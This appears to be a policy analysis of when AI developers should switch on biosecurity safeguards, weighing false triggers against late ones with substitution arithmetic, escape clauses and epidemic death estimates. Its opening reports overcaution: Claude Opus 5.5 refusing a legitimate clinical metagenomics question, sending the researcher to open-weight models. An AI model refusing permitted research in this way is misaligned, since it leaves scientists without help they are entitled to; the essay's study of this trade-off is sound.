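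The clearest example of a researcher switching to a rival comes from September 2026 and is described in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026). Clinical metagenomics identifies the microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing all the DNA in it. One method uses saponin, a soap-like substance, to break open human cells so that an enzyme can remove their DNA. Constantinides and Quick asked several models why this works best in very salty solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, some of them at two settings of reasoning effort.

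| Model | Grade | Cost | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75% and 85% | $0.61 and $0.99 | 19 and 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60% and 85% | $0.04 and $0.05 | 4 and 3 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70% and 75% | $0.30 and $0.36 | 9 and 5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 70% | $0.07 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 | |

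The test used a single question, as Constantinides and Quick acknowledge. Quick, an expert in the field, wrote the question and graded the answers. DeepSeek's grade rose by 25 points with more reasoning effort, which is as large as any gap between two models in the table, so the ranking means little. The result does show that a researcher whose question Opus 5.5 refused could get a good answer elsewhere for five cents.

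The novice trigger may not have caused that refusal. Opus 5 already has Anthropic's ordinary safeguards against novices, and it answered. According to its message, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, which suggests that the refusal came from something Anthropic had added to the ordinary safeguards. The refusal could also have been partly due to chance. The researchers describe Claude's filters as erratic, and report that in one week an Opus model refused to explain the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses.

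### Who can still get the best model

Researchers who can't or don't want to switch may be able to apply for verified access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals its models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards. A large institution can spread the effort of applying over many people. If an application takes 20 hours of paperwork, that is about two and a half minutes per scientist at a company with 500 scientists, and ten hours each at a start-up with two. The larger company may also already have a compliance office that knows how to answer the questions.

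A developer that chooses its partners one by one can favour large organisations even more. ITPro reported that Anthropic gave partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco early access to Mythos. That was a cybersecurity programme, so it isn't evidence against the novice trigger, but it illustrates who tends to get access first. If a similar programme in biology gave a few drug companies the best model eight weeks before everyone else, smaller competitors would have to work without it and would also fall behind the rivals who had it.

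Nobody appears to have measured this effect for biology. It would be small if independent researchers could qualify quickly, and large if verification in practice required a well-known employer. The difference matters for people like the researcher who designed a Lassa fever vaccine with DeepSeek's help.

### How substitution lowers the protection

A would-be attacker can switch models as easily as a biologist can. Once permissive alternatives exist, a safeguard prevents only the extra harm that the guarded model would have made possible:

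protection = share of dangerous requests stopped × (help from the guarded model − help from the best unguarded alternative)

Suppose the guarded model would give an attacker 10 units of help, its safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests, and no other model is useful to the attacker. The safeguards then prevent 9 units of help on average. If an open-weight model gives 7 units and every blocked attacker switches to it, the safeguards prevent only 0.9 × (10 − 7) = 2.7 units. If half of the blocked attackers switch, the safeguards prevent 0.9 × (10 − 3.5) = 5.85 units.

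Permissive alternatives exist. Even the best open-weight model in the BioTIER tests refused fewer than half of the questions that BioTIER's makers think the public shouldn't get answers to. SecureBio concludes that the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

How soon an alternative catches up is less certain. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for general capability, and the lag varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, but Epoch AI doesn't give a figure for biology. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, so the index may understate the true lag.

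The gap can also be much shorter than average. Claude Opus 4, the first model to get Anthropic's stronger protections, scores 143.4 on the index. Qwen3-235B, which scores 145.8, came out nine weeks later. The uncertainty ranges overlap here too, and neither score measures biology, but Opus 4 may have had its safeguards for only about two months before a freely downloadable model roughly matched its general capability.

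If Opus 4's safeguards were triggered by a false alarm, this makes no difference to safety, because novices couldn't have done serious harm with either model. If the alarm was correct, the safeguards delayed novices' access to dangerous help for a limited time. Even a few months' delay could be worthwhile, because governments and DNA suppliers can use it to prepare. And by the time open-weight models catch up with one closed model, developers have usually released a stronger one that they also need to guard.

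Substitution also reduces what legitimate users lose to a safeguard. A blocked biologist who can get 7 units of help elsewhere loses 3 units instead of 10, plus the time it takes to switch. In this example, substitution reduces the protection and the loss to biologists by the same proportion, so open-weight models don't by themselves show that a safeguard isn't worthwhile.

Early safeguards are harder to justify if attackers switch to competitors' models more readily than biologists do. They might, since a determined attacker will try several models, whereas a government scientist may only be allowed to use approved ones. But a novice may not know which model gives reliable answers, while a biologist can tell.

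### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

If a rival's unguarded model already gives nearly the same help, a developer can argue that its own safeguards no longer achieve much. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to act on that argument, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the rival's.

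Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The conditions would prevent a developer from dropping its safeguards secretly or entirely, but they leave a lot of room to relax them. Once a rival has made dangerous help widely available, almost any relaxation will seem to add little to the overall risk. Two developers with the same clause could also take turns relaxing, each staying slightly stricter than the other had been. The clause may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

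Anthropic used to have an escape clause too, which Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second expanded the clause, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic’s thresholds without equivalent measures.

Under its current policy, by contrast, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that cross CB-1, the threshold for novices, whatever other companies do. Most of its commitments that depend on competitors concern much more capable models that could automate the work of top research teams. Under a broader commitment, if a rival finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay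 a release to do so.

If a competitor's safeguards are lax, OpenAI may therefore have a reason to relax its own safeguards against novices. Anthropic has no such reason under its present policy, but it can rewrite that policy and has issued nine versions in under three years.

Keeping a safeguard regardless of what rivals do protects against a race to the bottom, but the safeguard's drawbacks remain even when its benefit has shrunk. In the earlier example, if an open-weight model gives 9 of the 10 units of help, the safeguards prevent less than one unit but still divert every biologist who asks about a virus. Someone who accepts the case for Anthropic's firmer commitment should still want the company to check how much protection its safeguards provide.

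Williams and Freund also write that when crossing a threshold leads to expensive measures, a developer has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed it. They add that an escape clause gives developers an incentive to argue that a release adds little risk even when it adds a lot. Competitive pressure can therefore delay triggers as well as make false ones more expensive.

### Rivals that tighten, and rules for everyone

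Some safeguards have strengthened despite competition. Over about three months, SecureBio saw Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse many more of the risky questions in BioTIER, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, according to Williams and Freund, and OpenAI took the same biological precaution two months after Anthropic did. Frameworks are weaker evidence than refusal rates, since a company can adopt one and still let its filters weaken. But the increase in Gemini's refusals is evidence against the assumption that every rival will exploit a careful developer's restraint.

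Shared rules would remove much of the competitive penalty, because no developer covered by them could win customers by dropping its safeguards. Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards and spare smaller companies unnecessary work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for such rules. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. Some shared rules already exist, including the Californian and European requirements that OpenAI's governance framework addresses.

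The anonymous biologist thinks such rules would achieve little because Chinese models would still be available, so regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. The strength of this objection depends on how much governments and suppliers could do with the extra months. It is stronger against rules that one country adopts alone, and no rule can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

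Shared rules would also remove the alternatives that limit the harm of a false trigger. If every model had the same safeguards in the earlier example, they would prevent 9 units of help to an attacker instead of 2.7, but a blocked biologist would lose all 10 units instead of 3. This would greatly increase both the protection from a correct trigger and the waste from a false one. A false trigger would probably also last longer, because governments rarely change a rule as fast as Anthropic retrained its classifier, which it did within two months of hearing complaints. The biologist gives the example of cryptography, which the United States once controlled as a munition.

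## Estimating the cost of triggering too late

A late trigger does harm only through a few people: those who try to make a weapon, succeed because of the model, and would have failed if the safeguards had been on. Five numbers determine how much harm to expect:

expected deaths = people who try each year × increase in each one's chance of success × deaths per success × years without safeguards × share of the harm that safeguards would have prevented

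Suppose that 10 people try to start an epidemic each year, that the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that an epidemic would kill a million people. If the safeguards come three months late and would have prevented half of the harm in that time, the delay causes 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1,250 expected deaths. This is an average over a 1-in-800 chance of a million deaths and a 799-in-800 chance of none.

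If novices still can't do serious harm with the model, the second number is close to zero and waiting costs almost nothing.

### From a test result to a death toll

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate most of these numbers for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus without help from a state or terrorist organisation and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He left out anthrax, chemical weapons and state programmes, so his total understates the danger from misuse as a whole.

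Righetti assumed that models had passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, they enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, they helped such people write attack plans that an expert panel rated satisfactory. The table gives his estimates, with arrows where passing the tests changes them.

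| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per year for every million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

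Righetti also assumed that one attack in five would start an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. With these inputs, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. The totals come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying the figures in the table doesn't reproduce them exactly.

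However, it comes close for the yearly chance (0.16% and 1.1%). It attributes about two thirds of the increase to the science and engineering graduates, a fifth to people without such a degree, and only an eighth to the biologists, who account for most of the risk before the models improve. If Righetti is roughly right, a novice trigger targets the people who account for most of the increase.

Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that people without a PhD would try twice as often once they were more likely to succeed. If they tried no more often, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Righetti thinks the number of people who try is one of the hardest inputs to estimate, and he expects more research to improve this estimate less than the others.

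The inputs also reinforce one another. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempts rise to one per million capable people. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

In another scenario, models also help people find new viruses that could cause an epidemic, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. That help is closer to what CB-2 covers, so the additional deaths shouldn't count as harm from a late novice trigger.

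Mid-2025 models probably didn't meet Righetti's first condition. In Active Site's trial, the largest gain consistent with the data was about seven percentage points, on a simplified and harmless version of the work. His estimate of 12,000 deaths a year applies to a model that has crossed a threshold, and nobody has shown that any model has crossed it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their answers are only partly independent support, since they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first.

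### What a larger group of experts predicted

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a larger survey, in which participants weren't shown anyone else's estimates first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

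The median expert put this chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the troubleshooting test that Anthropic used for Opus 4. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

The experts' answers do not establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Experts who imagine AI passing a test years earlier than expected may also imagine that it has improved at everything else. Their estimate would then reflect surprisingly fast progress in general, not just one good test score. Active Site's trial has since given a specific reason for doubt, because novices got little practical help from models that did very well on biology tests.

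In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report how a second group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists responded to that trial. Before they knew the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed the test that the earlier experts associated with a 1.5% risk. The two groups were different people, so nobody had necessarily changed their mind, but the second group evidently didn't treat the test score as a reason to raise the risk fivefold.

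The forecasters expected 27% of the novices with a model to complete the core laboratory tasks, and the virologists expected 40%, but only about 5% did. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A more alarming trial would have moved the forecasts further in the other direction. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without one, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%.

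| Whose estimate | What models make possible | Yearly risk otherwise | Yearly risk in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI matches the best virologists on VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Righetti | Another 10 in 100 graduates can make influenza, and plans are satisfactory | 0.15% | 1.05% |
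| Reviewers of Righetti | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | 25% of novices complete the laboratory tasks with a model, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing. Righetti counts only attacks by individuals and very small groups, while Parry and colleagues also include laboratory accidents, which no safeguard on a chatbot would prevent. The increases, which range from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, are therefore more useful than the levels.

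The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first round reported by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is 200 times as much. Someone who relies on the median should check whether they would make the same decision if the risk were 0.005% or 1%.

### What brings the risk back to 0.4%

The survey's estimate of a 0.4% yearly risk with mitigations applies to a scenario in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25% without mitigations, so the mitigations would remove 0.85 percentage points, or about 90% of the increase from AI. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% shortly after the 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario, so readers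 could easily mistake the reduction for 1.1 points.

To get that reduction, the experts assumed three measures:

- Developers of frontier models must keep the weights closed.
- Developers protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous help.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen orders.

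A developer that switches on its classifiers in time provides only part of this package. It can't make its rivals keep their weights closed or require DNA suppliers to screen. The 90% is therefore much too high as an estimate of what classifiers alone would prevent. It also describes a world without capable open-weight models, but such models now exist.

How much harm a classifier prevents depends on which other defences are in place. Suppose classifiers would stop half of all attacks and DNA screening would independently stop 80%. Without screening, classifiers prevent 50 attacks in every 100. With screening, only 20 would otherwise succeed, and classifiers prevent 10 of those. A late trigger therefore allows five times as many additional attacks to succeed where nobody screens DNA orders.

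CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues for both defences on the grounds that no single measure is enough. That is a good reason to have several layers, but it also means a developer can't credit its own layer with the whole benefit.

### Waiting for a laboratory trial

A developer that waits for proof leaves its model unprotected for as long as the proof takes. Active Site's participants worked from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper by Hong and colleagues is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the participants had finished, so the published result was already about an older generation of models.

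With Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths a year, and safeguards that would have prevented half of them, eight months of waiting would cost:

12,000 × 8/12 × 0.5 = 4,000 expected deaths

About three quarters of the eight months came after the last laboratory session. If a developer could act on the results as soon as the sessions ended, it would wait about eight weeks, and expected deaths would fall to roughly 900. Checking the results properly takes some time, but a developer needn't wait for the finished paper to switch on a classifier. Both figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out the months researchers need to design a trial and recruit participants.

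How much the delay matters also depends on how fast models are getting better at giving practical help. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with a model to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If that is right, year-old results are still fairly informative. But forecasts in this field have been wrong in both directions. Experts expected models to take much longer than they did to match virologists on a test, and then overestimated how much models would help novices in the lab.

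### Closed models and open-weight releases

With a closed model, a developer can correct a late trigger for every user at once. This may take days if the developer has already built the classifier, or several weeks if it has to retrain one. Some harm would outlast the correction, because an attacker could keep the answers they already had, and a thief could keep a stolen copy of the weights.

Still, a few unprotected weeks may do less harm than a simple calculation suggests. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Amateurs whose experiments keep failing need advice throughout that time. If the developer adds the missing safeguards after four weeks, most of them would lose the model's help while they still needed it.

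Nobody can add safeguards to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. To act in time, the developer has to withhold the weights or make the model safer before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data.

The table compares the harm from triggering safeguards too late under different conditions, again based on 12,000 extra deaths a year and protection that would have prevented half of them.

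| Release | Time without protection | Expected deaths from lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, corrected quickly | 4 weeks | About 460 |
| Closed model, corrected after a trial | 8 months | 4,000 |
| Open-weight model that a rival would have matched after four months | 4 months | 2,000 |
| Open-weight model that nobody else would have matched for three years | 3 years | 18,000 |

Releasing the weights of a uniquely capable model too early does about 40 times as much harm as leaving a closed one uncorrected for four weeks. The difference is much smaller if a similar open-weight model was about to appear anyway, because the release then only brings the danger forward. Developers have an obvious interest in believing that such a model was about to appear, and if they all reason this way about each other, each can release a dangerous model while considering its own contribution small.

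Governments could also require DNA screening during those three years, which would reduce the harm from copies that nobody can recall. But the developer can't count on this when it decides to publish, because it depends on other people.

### Reasons to think the cost is small

Sceptics can point out that attacks have been rare. According to a count Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. The groups that tried hardest didn't get far. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It failed several times to make biological agents, gave up and produced the nerve gas sarin instead. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person.

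Olvera points out that AI makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier too. An attacker who chose a bomb because it was cheaper and more predictable than a virus would still have that reason if both became easier. This is a serious objection to Righetti's assumption that better odds would double the number of attempts. Nearly half of his increase depends on that assumption.

The sceptics also question the evidence about the models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that current language models posed no immediate risk. An early study had suggested that students could get alarming help from chatbots, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies by the research organisation RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) included such a group, and neither found a statistically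 significant gain. Anthropic's study also had a comparison group and reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but it didn't give enough detail to judge the result. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three studies with a comparison group, so they weren't fully independent of each other.

Several of the people who wrote the review worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models. More importantly, the review covers models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Anthropic's later planning trial found a large gain with Opus 4, so the review is no longer good evidence that models don't help with planning.

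Peppin and colleagues' point about the rest of the process has held up better. They argue that an attacker needs materials, skill, a laboratory and a way of releasing the agent as well as information. Active Site's trial supports them on skill. Peppin and colleagues also asked researchers to study the whole process instead of one part, which Righetti tries to do in his estimate. His estimate doesn't confirm their conclusion, because a large enough gain in laboratory skill raises his total several times over even though the other requirements remain.

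Dean Ball's early 2024 essay *AI Biorisk*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, questions whether safeguards on models would prevent much even if the danger were real. Ball argues that knowledge and software spread easily, and that a person planning mass murder won't obey a rule about AI. A government would need to censor the internet to keep open models and datasets away from such a person. Ball would rather control the physical steps through export rules for DNA synthesis equipment, mandatory screening of orders, and identity checks at remotely operated laboratories.

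Ball's argument has become stronger as open-weight models have approached closed ones, because attackers have more alternatives. But it reduces the estimated harm of a late trigger only where governments enforce the controls he prefers. Until they do, a classifier on the most capable closed model may be one of the few defences that can be in place within weeks. Ball was also arguing mainly against compulsory rules for every model, whereas a company can safeguard its own product without policing anyone else's.

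### Rare attacks and very large losses

Years without an epidemic are weak evidence that the risk is low, because epidemics would be rare even if the risk were high. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, as Righetti estimates without the new capability, the probability of ten years without one is 98.5%. If the yearly chance has risen to 1.05%, that probability is still 90%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 48% after ten such years. We therefore can't learn from attacks that a trigger is late without waiting for the catastrophe itself.

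The record is also incomplete. For the poison ricin, Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. Police may not publicise the plots they stop, and abandoned plots may never become known.

Past evidence shows fairly well that very few people want to start an epidemic. New models mainly change what people can do, so they give no strong reason to discard that evidence. The failures of past groups are less reassuring. Aum Shinrikyo had the money and the intention but gave up because it couldn't do the work. If a future model could supply the missing skill, a similar group might not fail in the same way. But the cult's $60 million would have bought a good deal of human expertise, and the cult still failed, so expert advice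 may not be enough.

The average loss also depends heavily on the worst cases. To estimate how many people an epidemic would kill, Righetti compared the forecasts and several sources on past epidemics. Most gave an average between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Epidemics of that size, which nobody alive has seen, can therefore account for more than half of the expected loss, so judging the danger by a typical bioterrorist attack will miss most of it.

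This argument needs a limit, since an imagined catastrophe can be made large enough to justify almost any precaution. One check is whether people are as capable as nature of causing the worst epidemics. The forecasters thought epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely to have a human cause than the natural record would suggest, perhaps because such a virus is very hard to design. It also helps to look at the whole range of an estimate. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths once models pass his tests runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The low end is comparable to many ordinary public-health problems, while at the high end even a few weeks' delay would be very hard to defend.

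Righetti himself concludes that the danger would warrant action but not overreaction, and recommends specific safeguards that preserve the benefits for science and medicine. Vaccines and treatments save the most lives in very large epidemics, so if the worst cases make triggering safeguards too late more harmful, they also make it more harmful to block people working on a vaccine.

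## Combining the two errors in one decision

A developer deciding on safeguards against novices can't know which mistake it is about to make, but it can compare the two by how likely and how harmful each is. Suppose the safeguards cost everyone combined C a year, whether or not novices could do serious harm with the model. If novices could do such harm, the safeguards also prevent an average loss of B a year.

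| | Novices could do serious harm | Novices couldn't do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | People pay C and avoid B | People pay C for nothing |
| **Safeguards off** | People lose B | No loss |

A false trigger wastes C. Leaving necessary safeguards off costs B − C, because people lose B but save what the safeguards would have cost. If p is the probability that novices could do serious harm with the model, the developer should act when

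p × (B − C) > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C/B.

A small probability of danger is enough to justify acting when the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm they would prevent. If B is 20 times C, the break-even probability is 5%. At that point, 19 out of 20 triggers will be false, and the one correct trigger will make up for them. The developer needs a higher probability when the safeguards are more burdensome or prevent less harm, and if C is larger than B, it shouldn't act even if it is certain of the danger.

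B is a yearly average that already accounts for how rarely anyone attacks, and the probability p in this rule is not the chance of an attack. A developer that chooses a tiny p because attacks are rare therefore counts their rarity twice.

### An illustrative case

The figures in this case illustrate the method and don't estimate the cost or benefit of any real safeguard. In the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, safeguards and DNA screening together removed 0.85 percentage points of yearly epidemic risk. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people and preventing a death is worth $10 million, then

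B = 0.0085 × 100,000 × $10 million = $8.5 billion a year

or 850 expected deaths. For C, take either $500 million or $3 billion. The lower figure would be right if 100,000 researchers each lost an hour a week and an hour of their time was worth $100, and the higher one if they each lost six hours. Open-weight substitutes might also remove three quarters of the protection, which would reduce B to about $2.1 billion.

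The table gives the break-even probability in each case. It also includes two alternative values of B, one based on Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year and the other on his reviewers' estimate of 6,000. Both use his value of $8.75 million per life and assume that safeguards prevent half of the deaths.

| | Survey: B = $8.5 billion | Reviewers: B = $26 billion | Righetti: B = $52 billion |
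|---|---|---|---|
| C = $500 million, no substitutes | 5.9% | 1.9% | 1% |
| C = $500 million, with substitutes | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| C = $3 billion, no substitutes | 35% | 11% | 6% |
| C = $3 billion, with substitutes | 141% | 46% | 23% |

The 141% means that the developer should never act. It would be paying $3 billion a year to prevent a loss of $2.1 billion.

The survey's B is too high for classifiers alone, because the experts assumed other measures as well, and too low if epidemics kill more than the survey's minimum of 100,000 people. Smaller attacks add much less to the total. It would take eight or nine more attacks a year, each killing 100 people, to match 850 expected deaths.

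The p that a developer compares with these thresholds also has to refer to the same capability as B. The survey's B is the loss if half of non-experts can make influenza with AI, while Righetti's is the loss if only another 10 in every 100 graduates can. A model is much more likely to have reached Righetti's level than the survey's, so combining the probability from one scenario with the loss from the other gives a meaningless answer.

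When several levels of danger are possible, the developer can add up the expected benefits of safeguards at each level. Suppose it sees a 3% chance of the survey's scenario, in which safeguards prevent $8.5 billion in harm a year. It also sees a 15% chance of a smaller increase in risk, like the 0.4 percentage points a year that forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues added to their estimate for a hypothetical trial result. If safeguards prevented half of that increase, they would be worth $2 billion a year. The expected benefit is 3% × $8.5 billion + 15% × $2 billion = $555 million, which justifies safeguards that cost $500 million, although neither danger would justify them by itself.

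### When to act if the danger is still on its way

So far we have treated the capability as either real or not. Most people who worry about novices think models will eventually enable them to cause serious harm, but disagree about when. The developer then has to decide when to trigger safeguards rather than whether to.

Each month of waiting saves a twelfth of C but loses a twelfth of B if the capability has already arrived. The developer should therefore wait until the chance that it has arrived reaches C/B. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time over the next 24 months, that chance rises by about 4.2 percentage points a month, so the best date is 24 × C/B months from now.

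The next table uses the survey's B. For each case, it gives the best date to act and how much more people would lose, on average, over the 24 months if the developer acted on a different date.

| | Best date | Extra loss from acting now | Extra loss from acting after 12 months | Extra loss from waiting all 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = $500 million, no substitutes | Month 1.4 | $30 million | $1.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
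| C = $500 million, with substitutes | Month 5.6 | $120 million | $150 million | $1.2 billion |
| C = $3 billion, no substitutes | Month 8.5 | $1.1 billion | $180 million | $3.6 billion |
| C = $3 billion, with substitutes | Never | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion | None |

When safeguards impose little burden and there are no substitutes, the developer should act almost immediately, and it loses very little by acting a few weeks too soon. Even if it acts on the best date, there is a 94% chance that the trigger is early. If it is, users will live with the safeguards for an average of 11 months before anyone needs them. A long run of early triggers therefore doesn't show that the developer decided badly.

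When substitutes are available, it matters much less when safeguards start. In the second row, acting now and acting in a year give nearly the same total, so a developer and its critics could argue for months over a choice that makes little difference. With expensive safeguards, acting now is clearly worse than waiting a year.

These dates hold only if the capability is certain to arrive within the 24 months. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, the probability that it has already arrived rises half as fast, and each date doubles, to months 2.8, 11 and 17. The dates also hold only if the developer can switch on the safeguards the day it decides to. If the safeguards take three months to build, a developer whose best date is month 1.4 should have started building them already.

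In practice, capabilities arrive with new models. If a developer plans six releases and each is equally likely to be the one that makes serious harm possible, the chance that one of them has done so is 17% by the first release, 33% by the second and 50% by the third. The safeguards should come with the first release if the threshold is 5.9%, with the second if it is 24%, and with the third if it is 35%.

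### Waiting for a trial

A developer can also pay for better evidence. Suppose a wet-lab trial takes eight months and always gives the right answer, and the decision covers 24 months. The table shows the average loss from four policies, excluding the cost of the trial, with C at $500 million a year and B at $8.5 billion.

| | p = 20% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on throughout, no trial | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
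| Safeguards off throughout, no trial | $3,400 million | $510 million |
| Off during the trial, then follow the result | $1,270 million | $190 million |
| On during the trial, then follow the result | $470 million | $350 million |

At 20%, the best policy is to put provisional safeguards on and run the trial. Waiting with the safeguards off is worse than leaving them on and never running the trial, because eight months without safeguards cost more than the trial can save afterwards. At 3%, below the 5.9% threshold, the best policy is to keep the safeguards off until the result comes in. So C/B still determines what to do during the trial. The trial is valuable afterwards because the developer can stop paying for unnecessary safeguards or add ones it would otherwise have left off. At 20%, this is worth about $530 million.

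Real trials make mistakes. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real capability and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If the developer initially put the probability of a real capability at 20%, a reassuring result would lower it to 5%, just under the threshold, and the developer could remove the safeguards. But that would leave a 5% risk of the full loss, so the trial is now worth only about $80 million. If the trial had a 95% chance of detecting a real capability, a reassuring result would lower the probability to 1.3% and the trial would be worth about $400 million. Most of the value comes from being able to trust a reassuring result, which is a strong financial argument for large trials.

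If the developer started at 30%, a reassuring result from the weaker trial would lower its estimate to 8%, and the safeguards would stay on, as they would after an alarming result. A trial that can't change the decision has no value for that decision, so a developer should check whether a trial could change its decision before paying for it.

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected show roughly how much a real trial can change the expected benefit of safeguards. Active Site's result lowered the median forecast of the yearly outbreak risk by a tenth of a percentage point. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak and $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1 billion a year. If safeguards would have prevented half of that loss, the result reduced their expected benefit by $500 million, as much as the cheaper safeguards cost. This is an upper estimate, because the forecasts include laboratory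 accidents and some of the change may have had nothing to do with AI.

The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus noticeably more than their estimates of outbreak risk. They evidently think that much of the risk depends on things a laboratory trial doesn't measure, such as how many people try. We can therefore learn a lot about p from a trial, but much less about B. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so the trial may not be the only cause.

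Three quarters of the forecasters expected that no more than 7.5% of novices with a model would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. The repeat could still be worth its cost, because the result might surprise people, and the same forecasters had been badly wrong about the previous trial.

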